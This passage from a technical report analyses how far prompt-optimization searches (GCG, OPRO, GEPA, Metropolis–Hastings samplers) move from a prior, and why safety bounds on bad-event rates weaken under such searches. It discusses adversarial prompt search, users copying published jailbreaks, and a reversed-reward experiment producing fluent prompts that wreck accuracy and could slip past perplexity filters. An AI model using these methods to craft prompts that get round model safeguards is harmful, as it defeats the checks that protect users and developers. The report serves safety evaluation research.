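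The fixed amount depends on the language. A program written in language B also runs in language A if we put an interpreter for B in front of it, so K in A exceeds K in B by at most the interpreter's length. Theorists ignore such constants because they study very long strings. But an interpreter of 1,000 bytes is 8,000 bits, or 5,545 nats, while the negative log probability of a 20-token prompt under the uniform prior is only 207 nats. The constant can therefore be much larger than the term it is supposed to correct. For some languages, no constant bounds the difference. *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?* (2020) describes a universal machine that doubles every description length.

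The developer also has to fix the language before the search, since a language designed afterwards could give the winning prompt a one-bit name.

The universal prior is also hard to use in practice, because no program can compute K(x) for every x. Any program that prints x\* gives an upper limit on the charge for x\*, which is enough for a valid bound. But we can approach the universal prior's probabilities only from below, by running more and more programs and seeing what they print. The same is true of p_μ(E), for which a safety claim needs an upper limit.

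### The best prompt has a short description

A program can find the prompt described as "the highest-scoring prompt of 20 tokens" by scoring every 20-token string and printing the best one. If the language can call the model and the scorer, the program is short, and its length hardly depends on the length of the prompt. The table assumes 8 bits per character or instruction. The program takes 100 characters in an ordinary language, and four instructions plus the digits of the prompt's length in a language with built-in search.

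| Length of the prompt | Listing its tokens | Ordinary language | Language with built-in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 207 nats | 555 nats | 33 nats |
| 200 tokens | 2,075 nats | 560 nats | 39 nats |
| 2,000 tokens | 20,747 nats | 566 nats | 44 nats |

In the ordinary language, listing the tokens of a 20-token prompt still takes fewer nats than describing the search. For a long prompt, describing the search is much shorter. The optimum among 32,000²⁰⁰⁰ strings takes only 11 nats more to describe than the optimum among 32,000²⁰, so a short description no longer implies that a prompt was easy to find.

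The same problem arises for every search method, by the theorem about computable priors. The distribution of prompts that a search program returns diverges from the universal prior by at most the length of the program plus a constant. Running the search for a billion steps instead of one barely changes this bound, because the number of steps takes only a few digits to write.

Complexity theorists have long known a version of this argument. The survey *Average-Case Complexity* presents a theorem of Levin, Li and Vitányi about algorithms that answer yes-or-no questions. If an algorithm fails on at most a 1/n³ share of inputs of length n, weighted by the universal prior, then it fails on only finitely many inputs. The proof considers an input described as "the first input of length n on which the algorithm fails." That description needs only about log n bits, so the input's probability is roughly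 1/n, up to logarithmic factors, which exceeds the total failure probability allowed once n is large. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) applies the idea to optimization. For any computable search method, the function on which it does worst has a short description, so average performance under the universal prior worsens in proportion to the worst case.

The difficulty disappears, at least formally, if the language can't refer to the model. A program that searches for the best prompt would then have to contain the model's weights, which take 112 billion bits for 7 billion parameters at 16 bits each. Listing the prompt's tokens takes far fewer bits.

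### Charging for computing time

Another remedy is to limit how long a program may run. Going through all 20-token strings takes about 10⁹⁰ scorings, so any realistic time limit excludes that search. The best prompt's description length then rises to the length of the shortest program that finishes in time, which may be the plain list of tokens. *Theory and Applications of Probabilistic Kolmogorov Complexity* (2022) uses the gap between time-limited and unlimited description length, called computational depth. Under a strong assumption about removing randomness from algorithms, this gap determines how long the hardest inputs take for problems that are easy on average. When a prompt has a large gap, producing it from its shortest description takes a lot of computation.

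But a fixed limit still admits every search that fits within it. If a gradient-based search needs 100,000 scorings and the limit is a million, its result costs no more than the search program. Charging for time gradually works better. Split the prior into rounds, give round k a share of 2⁻ᵏ, and let programs in that round run for at most 2ᵏ units of time. A program of l bits that needs T units then gives its output a charge of at most

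l + log₂ T + 1 bits.

If one scoring is the unit of time, a program that tries 1,000 pseudorandom prompts and prints the best has a time penalty of log(1,000), or 6.9 nats, which is the log n in the best-of-n bound. The exhaustive search has a time penalty of 207 nats, exactly the number needed to list the tokens, so its short description no longer gives it any advantage.

The 100,000 scorings in the gradient-based search add only 11.5 nats to its total. If the language has a built-in instruction for this search, the total may be about 45 nats, compared with 207 for the list. The 11.5 nats reasonably account for the computing time, but gradients may lead the search to a prompt that 100,000 blind draws would almost never match.

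### A base measure that already contains the optimizer

The inequalities still hold, because they only require a prior fixed before the search, and the universal prior meets that condition. But a small divergence now means something different, and we can see why without Kolmogorov complexity. If we take any ordinary prior and move half its probability onto whatever prompt a powerful optimizer would return, a search that always returns this prompt diverges from the new prior by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats. That is less than the 0.81 nats the KL formula allows for the best of five draws.

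So a small divergence can mean that little selection took place, or that the base measure already contained the optimizer. Measuring the baseline bad-event rate sometimes distinguishes the two. Giving the three prompts of the earlier example equal shares raised the mixture's rate to 0.30, which a short test would detect. But if the optimizer's share of the prior is one in a trillion, selecting its prompt gives a divergence of 27.6 nats, and the prompt adds less than one in a trillion to the baseline rate, so no feasible test would find it.

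Asking how someone would sample from the base measure is more reliable. In best-of-n, the draws come before the scores, so the divergence reflects only the choice among the draws. Sampling from the universal prior means running random programs, some of which are optimizers that use the score. *Average-Case Complexity* covers only distributions that a program can sample quickly. That rules out the exhaustive search, but for prompts the sampler must also have no access to the score, because a fast sampler could otherwise run a gradient-based search.

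The distribution of user prompts can fail this test too. Once people copy published jailbreaks or use software that optimizes their prompts before sending them, a prompt drawn from that distribution may be the result of somebody else's search. A developer can avoid this by using logs from before the model was released, which contain no prompts optimized against it. But those logs also omit whatever users have learned since, so a low bad-event rate in them is weak evidence about the rate on prompts the service receives now.

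## Does a step-by-step search still count as bounded selection?

A search that uses each score to choose its next candidates can select far more strongly than the number of candidates suggests. Suppose exactly one string of 20 tokens makes a model misbehave, and the score is the number of leading tokens that match it. With a vocabulary of 32,000, a search can try every token in the first position, keep the one that raises the score, and move on to the next position. It finds the string within 640,000 trials. The same number of independent draws from the uniform prior would find it with probability below 10⁻⁸⁴.

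The proof of the factor-n bound adds up each candidate's probability of lying in the target set and assumes that every candidate follows μ. In this search, every candidate for the last position already has 19 correct tokens, so it follows a very different distribution.

### Counting answers instead of candidates

We derive a valid bound here by counting the answers the search can receive. Suppose it receives T answers, each with k possible values, such as "the seventh rewrite scored best" or "accept this edit". The final prompt depends only on these answers and on the search's own random choices, such as its starting point.

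Now run a second copy of the search with the same random choices, but replace each answer with one drawn uniformly at random from the k values. Whatever the real answers are, the random ones match all of them with probability 1/kᵀ, and then both copies return the same prompt. So for any set G of prompts, the second copy returns a member of G at least 1/kᵀ times as often as the first:

q(G) ≤ kᵀ · μ₀(G),

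where μ₀ is the distribution of final prompts under random feedback. The KL divergence of q from μ₀ is at most T log k. If the answers have different numbers of possible values, those numbers are multiplied together. The same factor applies to a single response to the final prompt, with p_μ₀(E) as the baseline.

A step-by-step search still counts as bounded selection if the base measure is the distribution of prompts it produces under random feedback. A developer can sample from this base measure by running the search that way, then test how often the resulting prompts cause a bad event. Sampling from the universal prior, by contrast, runs some programs that optimize the real score.

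No smaller factor works for every search with the same k and T. For example, the search for the 20-token string needs 20 answers, each identifying one of 32,000 tokens. It always returns the target under real feedback, but does so with probability 32,000⁻²⁰ under random feedback.

The random answers don't have to be uniform. If a search tests 1,000 edits and always accepts exactly 20, the surprisal of matching all its decisions is 693 nats with a fair coin and 98 nats with a coin that accepts 2% of the time. The developer has to choose the coin before the search, like any other part of the base measure.

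### What the limit comes to

A search that keeps the best of 20 rewrites in each of eight rounds scores 160 prompts. Its limit is 8 log 20, or 24 nats, whereas 160 independent draws have a limit of 5.1 nats. The table shows other ways to divide 160 scorings.

| Rounds | Rewrites per round | Limit in nats | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 160 | 5.1 | 160 |
| 4 | 40 | 14.8 | 2.6 million |
| 8 | 20 | 24.0 | 26 billion |
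| 20 | 8 | 41.6 | 10¹⁸ |
| 80 | 2 | 55.5 | 10²⁴ |

If the rewrites in each round are independent draws given the prompt they start from, the KL formula applies to each round. The limit on the KL divergence for eight rounds of 20 rewrites then falls to 8 × (log 20 − 19/20), or 16.4 nats.

A search approaches these limits only if partial progress raises the score. Suppose a target prompt needs eight particular changes, and the search makes one change per round, choosing from 20 options of which only one is right. If every right choice raises the score, the search always reaches the target. Random choices would reach it once in 26 billion runs. If the score rises only when all eight changes are right, the first seven choices are guesses and the score can guide only the last, so the search does just 20 times better than chance.

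For token searches such as GCG, the limit soon becomes useless. With 500 steps and 512 candidates per step, it is 500 log 512, or about 3,100 nats. Under the uniform prior, every 20-token string has a surprisal of only 207 nats, which the limit exceeds after 34 steps.

That count also leaves out the gradients. We can include them by treating the substitution the search makes at each step as the answer. There are 20 × 32,000 possible substitutions, so 500 steps allow about 6,700 nats. Under random feedback, each step puts a random token in a random position, and 500 steps almost certainly replace every token of the starting string. μ₀ is then practically uniform over 20-token strings, so counting answers in a long token search gives practically the uniform prior again.

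*BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) ran a search of about this size, with a term for the prompt's prior probability in its objective. The search made 500 passes over a 20-token prompt, proposing a change at each position in turn. These 10,000 accept-or-reject decisions allow at most about 6,900 nats of selection, not counting gradients.

### The same problem in data analysis

Statisticians face this problem when an analyst uses the result of one test to choose the next test on the same data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) prove a closely related counting bound in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. Suppose any analysis chosen in advance gives a misleading result on a random dataset with probability at most β. After T answers, each with k possible values, the analyst can end up with at most kᵀ different analyses, so the chance that the chosen analysis gives a misleading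 result is at most kᵀβ.

In a prompt search, the dataset is the set of N validation examples that supply the scores. Putting the count into Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of

√( [ T log k + log(1/δ) ] / 2N ).

With 1,000 examples and a 5% chance of failure, the margin is 11.6 percentage points for eight rounds of 20 prompts and 6.4 points for 160 prompts chosen in advance. This assumes that the validation examples influence the prompts only through the scores.

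Dwork and colleagues also define max-information, the logarithm of the largest factor by which knowing an algorithm's output can raise the probability of any dataset. It limits how much more likely any combination of dataset and output is than it would be if the output came from a separate dataset. The base measure here is the search's output on fresh data rather than on random answers. If we set aside exceptions with total probability β, max-information is at most T log k + log(1/β) nats, and the limits for successive steps add.

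Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, use an average instead of a worst case. Their "information usage", I, is the mutual information between the choice of result and the measured values of all the candidates. For an accuracy averaged over N independent examples, they bound the average overstatement by √(I/(2N)). With 1,000 examples, the bound is 11 points for an information usage of 24 nats and 5 points for 5.1 nats.

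Mutual information is an average, so it is a poor guide to rare failures. By a formula from Dwork and colleagues, one bit of mutual information could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 2.5%, while one bit of max-information could raise it to at most two in a million.

The analyst can reduce overfitting by accepting less precise answers. In Russo and Zou's model, the error after T exact answers can grow as √T, but adding suitable noise to each answer limits the growth to T^(1/4). After 10,000 answers, these factors are 100 and 10. Dwork and colleagues propose Thresholdout, which reports the training score unless the holdout score differs noticeably. The number of queries it can handle grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided few of those queries overfit.

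Like the PAC-Bayes bounds, these results limit only the error in the score. If one of 20 rewrites is so much better that it would score highest on any validation set, selecting it doesn't inflate the score, but the search has still moved log 20 nats relative to random feedback.

### Searches in which a language model rewrites the prompt

In many recent searches, a language model writes the candidate prompts. Zhou and Ou describe an early method, APE, that has a model infer task instructions from examples and keeps the ones that score best. If the model draws the instructions independently, APE is ordinary best-of-n with a prior conditioned on the examples. In Zhou and Ou's tests with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, APE's prompts averaged 60% accuracy across 24 tasks.

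*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds feedback with OPRO, which shows a language model earlier prompts with their scores and asks for up to eight new ones at each step. On grade-school mathematics, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step" reached 80.2%, compared with 71.8% for "Let's think step by step" and 34.0% with no instruction. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024) reproduces a template with scores from 0 to 100. If these are whole numbers, eight scores carry at most 37 nats per step. After five steps the limit is 185 nats, which exceeds the 156 nats for an instruction of about 15 tokens under the uniform prior.

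*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) also returns written feedback. The search starts with a pool containing one prompt. At each step it picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model then reads the results and writes a revision. If the revision does better on those tasks, the search runs it on the full validation set. When picking from the pool, the search favors prompts that have the best score on at least one validation task, even if their average is lower.

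The table gives budgets in evaluations, where one evaluation is one run on one example. The last two rows come from *Batching the Reflective Optimization Loop* (Zhang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026), which modifies GEPA to test several revisions at once.

| Search | Budget | Starting point or comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Qwen3 8B, six tasks | 1,839–7,051 per task | 45.2% with the original prompts | 54.9% |
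| Batched GEPA, mathematics | 5,000 | 68.9% with one revision at a time | 72.1% |
| Batched GEPA, fact checking | 3,000 | 49.0% with one revision at a time | 60.0% |

GEPA raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average across six tasks from 53.0% to 65.2%. On Qwen3 8B, GEPA gained 9.6 points, while a reinforcement learning method that updates the model's weights from numerical rewards gained 3.7 points with 24,000 evaluations per task.

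A search with few steps can still receive a lot of feedback. In the mathematics experiment, the unbatched search took 219 steps, and 17% of them led to a full validation on 100 problems. A coin with that acceptance rate matches the accept-or-reject decisions with a surprisal of about 100 nats. If each problem is marked right or wrong, the 37 or so full validations can add up to about 2,600 nats. Reporting only whole-number averages would reduce that to about 170, but the search uses the individual marks to choose its next prompt. Agrawal and colleagues found that this way of choosing gained 12.4 points on four tasks, while always revising the prompt with the best average gained 6.1.

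Batching reduces the number of times the search can build on its own results. Testing four revisions at a time cut the steps from 219 to 45. With eight at a time, the final mathematics prompt scored two points lower on the test set than on the validation set, compared with nine points for the unbatched search. Zhang and colleagues connect this to research on adaptive data analysis, and it fits the table of 160 scorings, where wider rounds have lower limits. But the evidence that batching reduces overfitting is weak, because each gap has a sampling error of about five points, given 100 validation problems and 168 test problems, and on fact checking both searches scored higher on the test set than on the validation set.

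*Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), another GEPA variant, uses 20 full validations instead of 30 and reports gains of up to 11.2 points over the starting system. With fewer validations, we have fewer answers to count, but the written feedback remains.

### Written feedback and capable rewriters

A right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, or 0.69 nats. A 50-token error message at perplexity 30 has a surprisal of about 170 nats. To include such messages in the bound, we sample the random feedback from a fixed language model, so each real message adds its surprisal under that model to the bound. A single message can then add more than an entire short prompt. In one GEPA experiment on code for specialized chips, the feedback also included passages from technical manuals, retrieved according to the error.

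Most of the words in an error message will not affect the next prompt, so the limit greatly overstates the selection. But some details do affect it. One prompt that GEPA wrote for a document-search system gives "Madeira archipelago population in 2011" as an example query, for cases where a document covers a small parish but the question concerns the wider region. GEPA could not have got that example from a score. On one task, GEPA needed only six training runs to match the reinforcement learning method's best validation score. Six right-or-wrong marks carry at most 4.2 nats of information, although validation scores also helped choose the prompt.

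The choice of examples the rewriter reads also matters. *AdaGEPA* (2026) reports that improving on the feedback examples does not reliably raise the best score on the full validation set. According to *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), a related method called SkillOpt accepts an edit only if the score on separate examples beats the best so far. This check gives one bit per edit, but the language model proposing the edits has also read the earlier failures and successes, so counting only that bit would miss most of the feedback.

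A capable rewriter is itself an optimizer. Yang and colleagues asked language models to find two numbers that minimize an error, without showing them the formula. If the error fell as a model moved from (8, 7) to (8, 6) to (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next. On average, it needed about 17 distinct guesses when the answer lay inside the region where the search started, and about 116 in one case far outside it. A blind search would have to test many directions to find the one GPT-4 inferred from three scores.

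The feedback bound does not count the rewriter's skill as selection, because the same rewriter also produces the base measure. GEPA's transfer experiment shows how much this can leave out. Prompts developed using only Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts developed on GPT-4.1 Mini itself. The Qwen3 8B search received no answers from GPT-4.1 Mini. If we take that search's output as the base measure, the factor for selection against GPT-4.1 Mini is one, despite the 9.0-point gain.

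The same skill can make a model worse. Agrawal and colleagues reversed GEPA's reward and let it add trivia to an instruction for competition mathematics. The resulting prompt mentioned honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, but still specified the correct answer format. GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because it ended its responses with the format's placeholder instead of an answer. The prompt is readable English, so a filter for improbable text might well miss it.

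We could count the rewriter's words as answers too, so that its skill isn't hidden in the baseline. The limit would then include the surprisal of everything the rewriter writes, measured under a text model that knows nothing about the search. But the surprisal of the final prompt alone is already a valid limit relative to that model, and it is usually much smaller.

### Equivalent n

Instead of counting feedback, we can ask how hard the same score would be to reach by blind sampling. If a search reaches score s, its equivalent n is

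equivalent n = 1 / μ(prompts that score at least s).

A prompt's equivalent n is the average number of independent draws from μ needed to find a prompt that scores at least as well. It counts all such prompts together, so an improbable wording doesn't by itself make it large. In the earlier example, suppose the gibberish prompt D acts and scores exactly like the dangerous prompt C, and no other prompt scores as high. D's surprisal is 230 nats, but its equivalent n is 1,000, because C has prior probability 0.001. If D scored even slightly higher than C, its equivalent n would jump to 10¹⁰⁰, so it makes sense to count prompts that score within a small margin of s.

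The returned prompt belongs to the set of prompts that score at least s, so the logarithm of the equivalent n is at most the prompt's surprisal. "Is this hate speech?" has a surprisal of 17.4 nats under the task-conditioned prior of Madras and colleagues, so the equivalent n is at most 36 million. It is probably far smaller, since other short wordings of the question should work about as well.

If a search always reaches s, the feedback bound also limits its equivalent n relative to μ₀ to kᵀ. Suppose each rewrite changes the score by an independent, normally distributed amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. Keeping the best of 20 rewrites gains 1.87 points on average, so eight rounds gain 14.9. Under random feedback, eight successive rewrites gain that much only about once in 15 million runs. The search therefore needs 160 scorings to reach a gain that would take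 about 15 million blind draws. This corresponds to 16.6 of the 24 nats the bound allows, though real rewrites are unlikely to keep adding gains this steadily.

A developer can estimate a small equivalent n directly by drawing prompts from μ, scoring them and counting how many reach s. If the true value is 1,000, then 10,000 draws give about ten successes and an estimate with a typical error of about a third. With 100 examples per prompt, this takes a million evaluations, 200 times the budget of the batched mathematics search. If none of N draws reaches s, the equivalent n is probably above N/3, but the draws give no upper bound.

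Comparing a search with an average draw is a poor way to estimate its equivalent n. Zhou and Ou plotted their search's progress against the mean of 100 strings sampled from the prior, and the search ended with better values. But when scores are symmetric, about half of all draws beat the mean, so merely beating it corresponds to an equivalent n of about two. Comparing the search with the best of the 100 strings would be more informative.

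For larger values the developer has to extrapolate, and the answer depends heavily on the assumed tail. Suppose 300 draws have an average accuracy of 60% and a standard deviation of five points, and a search reaches 90%. If accuracies are normally distributed, the equivalent n is about a billion. If they follow an exponential distribution with the same average and spread, it is about 1,100. Extreme-value forecasts could replace such guesses, but Jones and colleagues tested theirs only up to 900 times beyond the sample size.

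The scores should also come from examples the search has not used, because a lucky validation score inflates the equivalent n. Few prompts drawn from the prior might match the training error of Madras and colleagues' accuracy-optimized prompt, but that prompt did hardly better than the handwritten one on new examples.

If a prompt is drawn afresh from μ, restricted to prompts that score at least s, its probability of causing a bad event E is at most the equivalent n times p_μ(E). This bound does not cover the prompt the search returns, which may behave unlike others with the same score. If the equivalent n is 1,000, a developer can get the guarantee by discarding the search's prompt and sampling from μ until another scores at least as high. At 15 million, that would take far more compute than the search itself.

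## Can a search be made to stay close to a prior over prompts?

Drawing prompts from μ until one scores high enough keeps the result close to the prior, but takes too many draws when good prompts are rare. Several recent methods instead build the prior into the search. Some penalize improbable prompts in the score, and others try to sample from the posterior over prompts. Only posterior sampling limits the average distance from the prior by an amount that depends on how often ordinary prompts already produce the wanted output. As before, steps without a cited source are derived in this report.

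### Penalizing improbable prompts and sampling from the posterior

Suppose someone wants the model to produce a particular response y, such as the name of a tennis player, and looks for a prompt that does this. The simplest search maximizes log p(y|x) and ignores the prior. A penalized search maximizes

log p(y|x) + λ · log μ(x),

where λ is the weight on the prior. A posterior sampler draws a prompt at random from

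P(x|y) = μ(x) · p(y|x) / p_μ(y).

With λ = 1, the penalized search looks for the single most probable prompt under this posterior.

An example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose 1,000 ordinary wordings of a question each have prior probability 10⁻⁶ and produce y 50% of the time. One trick wording has the same prior probability but produces y 90% of the time. A gibberish string has prior probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and produces y 99% of the time. No other prompt ever produces y.

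| Procedure | Prompt returned | Probability of y | KL divergence from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the score | Gibberish | 0.99 | 230 nats |
| Maximize the score plus log prior | Trick wording | 0.90 | 13.8 nats |
| Sample from the posterior | An ordinary wording, 99.8% of the time | 0.50 | 6.9 nats |

The trick wording may have harmful side effects that the score doesn't measure. The penalized search returns it every time, while the posterior sampler returns it about once in 560 runs. The penalized search ranks the trick wording above ordinary wordings for every λ, because it is just as probable under the prior and scores better.

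The penalty behaves this way because it also discourages variety. If a search returns prompts with distribution q, then

average of log μ(x) = −KL(q‖μ) − entropy of q.

A penalized search can therefore improve its objective by always returning the same prompt. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) analyzes a penalty on the KL divergence alone, used when training a model's responses. The best distribution is then the original one multiplied by the exponential of the reward and rescaled by a constant, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) writes as Z. If we apply the same algebra to prompts and use log p(y|x) as the reward, Z is p_μ(y) and the best distribution is the posterior.

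### How far posterior sampling can move

No probability exceeds one, so p(y|x) ≤ 1 and the definition of the posterior gives

P(x|y) / μ(x) ≤ 1 / p_μ(y).

This is the factor-n bound with 1/p_μ(y) in place of n. Taking logarithms and averaging over the posterior gives the exact divergence,

KL( P(x|y) ‖ μ(x) ) = log [ 1/p_μ(y) ] − average surprisal of y under the sampled prompts,

which is at most log(1/p_μ(y)), the surprisal of the target output under the output mixture. In the example, p_μ(y) is about one in 2,000, so the limit is 7.6 nats.

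Someone could draw a prompt from μ, sample one response, and repeat until the response is y. The prompt that produces y is an exact sample from the posterior, and finding it takes 1/p_μ(y) attempts on average, which is why the bound matches n. A better algorithm may find such a prompt faster, but it samples from the same distribution, so the bound doesn't change.

If the developer then draws a new response to the sampled prompt, the probability of a bad event E is at most p_μ(E)/p_μ(y). Like the bound for blind search, this one holds on average over the prompts the sampler might return, so the probability for a particular prompt can exceed it.

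The limit is small when ordinary prompts already produce the target fairly often. For a name that appears once in 100,000 responses, the limit is 11.5 nats. For a long passage, the limit can be very loose because, unlike the exact formula, it doesn't subtract the passage's surprisal under the ideal prompt, which may still be hundreds of nats.

### Sampling prompts by small edits

Nando Tezoh and colleagues argue that unreadable prompts result from leaving out the prior. They call the score-only problem ill-posed and propose sampling from the posterior instead. But penalized GCG returned gibberish from random starts even though readable questions would have scored better on its objective, so part of the problem is that the search fails to find better-scoring prompts.

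Their sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which builds up a sample through many small random edits:

1. Start with a readable question. A second model, trained on reversed text, writes one from the answer.
2. Propose an edit. The sampler replaces one or two tokens with probability 0.6, inserts a token with probability 0.2 or deletes one with probability 0.2. A language model supplies the new tokens.
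3. Compute how much the edit changes μ(x) · p(y|x), and correct for any difference between the chance of proposing the edit and the chance of proposing its reverse.
4. If the corrected ratio is at least one, accept the edit. Otherwise accept it with probability equal to the ratio, and keep the old prompt if the edit fails.
5. Repeat many times and return the last prompt.

The unknown constant p_μ(y) cancels in the ratio, so the sampler doesn't need to calculate it. For the earlier prompts A and C, with the bad event as the target, μ(x) · p(y|x) is 909 times as large for C as for A. If the sampler is as likely to propose C from A as A from C, it always accepts a move from A to C and accepts the reverse move with probability 1/909. In the long run it spends 909 times as long at C as at A, which matches the ratio of their posterior probabilities.

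*Textual Bayes* (2025) applied Metropolis–Hastings to prompts, with a language model proposing the edits and a prior that the developer can express in ordinary text. It predates the work of Nando Tezoh and colleagues, who say they know of no earlier work that treats prompt learning as sampling.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues ran their sampler and GCG on the same 371 question–answer pairs, using the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B as both the prior and the answering model. They compared the resulting prompts with the original questions on confidence (the probability of the answer given the prompt) and fluency (the probability of the prompt itself).

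| Method | Starting prompt | Confidence | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Random | Much higher than the original | Far lower |
| GCG with the prior | Random | About the same | Far lower |
| GCG with the prior | Readable | Lower | Somewhat lower |
| Posterior sampler | Readable | Slightly lower | Closest to the original |

A language model also judged which of four prompts would most naturally lead to the target answer. It chose the sampler's prompt 329 times, compared with 6 for penalized GCG, 13 for plain GCG and 23 for a method that optimizes the model's internal token vectors. These counts overstate the advantage of sampling, because the sampler started from a readable question and the other three methods started from random tokens. The judge also had instructions to take non-English characters into account. When penalized GCG also started from a readable question, the sampler was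 only slightly better on confidence and fluency.

Many of the sampled prompts are readable but don't recover the original question. When the original question asked what year the Petrified Forest became a national park, the sampler returned "when did the first superamas song come out", and the model answered 1987 instead of 1962. Posterior sampling can produce such misses even when it works perfectly. Many questions can have the same year as their answer, so the year gives little reason to prefer the right question over one that is more probable under the prior and sometimes gets the same answer.

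### What an acceptance rate of 2% implies

The bound applies only if the chain has mixed, meaning it has run long enough that its current prompt is distributed according to the posterior, regardless of where the chain started. Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that the sampler accepted about 2% of proposed edits in the later steps, and they conclude that the chains started in good regions and were making precise local changes. They also consider the chains well mixed because two ways of proposing tokens led to similar average values of μ(x) · p(y|x).

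A search that rarely accepts edits can remain far from its target distribution. If the chain accepts an edit to the starting prompt with probability a, it is still at that prompt after t proposals with probability at least (1 − a)ᵗ. Brown and Jones (2022) prove in *Lower bounds on the rate of convergence for accept-reject-based Markov chains* that, in continuous spaces, this is also a lower bound on the distance between the chain's distribution and the target, measured as the largest difference in the probability of any set. For strings, we have to subtract the starting prompt's posterior probability from this bound.

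If a chain accepts 2% of proposals, the chance that it has never moved is 82% after ten proposals, 13% after 100 and 0.004% after 500. So a chain with a low acceptance rate can still mix if it runs long enough. But 2% is an average over many chains, and some may be much slower. A chain that accepts one proposal in 1,000 has a 37% chance of still being at its start after 1,000 proposals.

It is also much easier for a chain to move away from its starting prompt than to mix. "Who won the most Wimbledon titles" and "which tennis player was born in Basel" both lead to Roger Federer, but a series of small edits from one to the other passes through ungrammatical sentences that are very improbable under the prior. Two chains that start near the first question can therefore agree perfectly even though neither has reached the second. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) warns that Metropolis–Hastings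 on language model text may need exponentially many steps when the proposals or the starting point are poor. A better test would start chains for the same answer from very different questions and check whether they reach the same mix of prompts.

If the chain stops at a distance d from the posterior, the probability that it returns a prompt from a given set is at most d plus the bound on that set's posterior probability. A distance of 0.01 hardly affects average performance, but it makes the guarantee useless for a one-in-a-million danger, because the bound can't be lower than 0.01.

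### When a better objective gives worse answers

BayesPO, by Zhou and Ou, also defines a posterior over prompts but uses it to improve instructions for whole tasks. Its objective is an energy equal to the surprisal of the prompt plus the surprisal of the correct outputs on six examples, so lower energy means higher posterior probability. The sampler uses gradients to guide changes to one token at a time and runs eight chains at different temperatures. Hotter chains more readily accept changes that raise the energy, so they can cross regions of improbable text and pass good prompts to the main chain.

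Zhou and Ou use a poem by Li Bai to show why the extra chains are needed. The sampler had to restore a missing line. A single chain started at a plausible but wrong line of the poem and was still there after 4,000 rounds. Nine chains at different temperatures found the correct line.

On 24 instruction tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, BayesPO started from prompts that APE had found and raised average accuracy from 60.04% to 63.23%. Accuracy rose on 13 tasks, fell on nine and stayed the same on two. Much of the gain came from one task, extracting the second letter of a word. The average gain on the other 23 tasks was 1.0 point.

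| Task | Energy before and after (nats) | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Second letter | 178 → 91 | 10% → 63% |
| Word in context | 236 → 129 | 8% → 34% |
| Difference of two numbers | 86 → 72 | 100% → 100% |
| Words starting with a given letter | 191 → 141 | 33% → 14% |
| Membership (picking out the animals) | 324 → 147 | 81% → 49% |

On the membership task, the new prompt added a requirement about length that probably fitted the six examples by chance. Six examples are too few for the prior to prevent this. The earlier formula for a known prompt, with six examples and a 5% chance of failure, gives a margin of 100 percentage points at a surprisal of only 9 nats.

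BayesPO returns the lowest-energy prompt that the main chain visited, not a posterior sample, so the more thoroughly it explores, the closer it comes to the penalized search with λ = 1. The sampling bound doesn't apply, because the chains start from APE's prompts and the energy falls far below its starting value, which means the early prompts are not posterior samples. If every visited prompt, considered alone, did follow the posterior, choosing among 1,000 of them would add at most log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to the limit.

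The energy still gives a weaker limit. Both of its parts are positive, so the returned prompt's surprisal is at most its energy, which is 147 nats for the membership task. The same number limits the divergence of an exact posterior sampler, because the mixture's probability of the six outputs is at least what this one prompt contributes.

Exact sampling wouldn't have helped on the membership task either, because the original prompt was about 10⁷⁷ times less probable under the posterior than the worse prompt that replaced it. If the examples that define the posterior are unrepresentative, a sampler can stay within its limit and still return prompts that do badly on new examples.

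### When a rewriting model supplies the prior

Zhang, Lian and Li (2026), in *Verbalized Particle Posterior*, apply a similar idea to models that return text but no probabilities. They keep ten prompts, each stating a rule in plain language, such as that the label is 1 when the digits sum to an even number. A language model receives a prompt's mistakes on ten examples and rewrites the rule. If the new rule gives those examples at least as high a likelihood as the old one, it replaces the old prompt. Otherwise it replaces it with probability equal to the new likelihood divided by the old. For classification, each additional mistake multiplies the likelihood by 0.05/0.95, so a rewrite with one more mistake has about a 5% chance of acceptance.

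This rule leaves out both the prior and the correction for how the model proposes rewrites, as Zhang, Lian and Li acknowledge. They can't compute either without the model's probabilities, and they describe the result as only close to posterior sampling.

Suppose that, if every rewrite were accepted, the prompts would settle into a long-run distribution ν, with moves between any two prompts equally common in both directions. In this favourable case, the simplified, likelihood-only rule samples exactly from a distribution proportional to ν(x) times the likelihood. The prior is replaced by ν, which depends on how the rewriting model tends to change prompts.

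*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) uses a related effect on purpose, chaining GPT-4's successive inferences to sample from the model's own prior. In the rule-finding method, however, the rewriting model sees the correct answers, so its ν already favours rules that fit the data. The acceptance step then counts the same evidence again. As with feedback counting, a small divergence from ν could hide a lot of optimization by the rewriter. Each prompt also gets only 20 proposed rewrites, so the result may still depend heavily on the starting prompt.

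The acceptance step is still useful as a filter. On the even-sum task, average accuracy was 97.2% with it and 75.0% when the method accepted every rewrite. But these were small artificial tasks. The result shows that rejecting bad rewrites helps, but it doesn't show that the surviving prompts follow a posterior.

### The price of staying close

A posterior sampler reaches a lower score than a maximizer would, as both the trick-wording example and the comparison with plain GCG showed.

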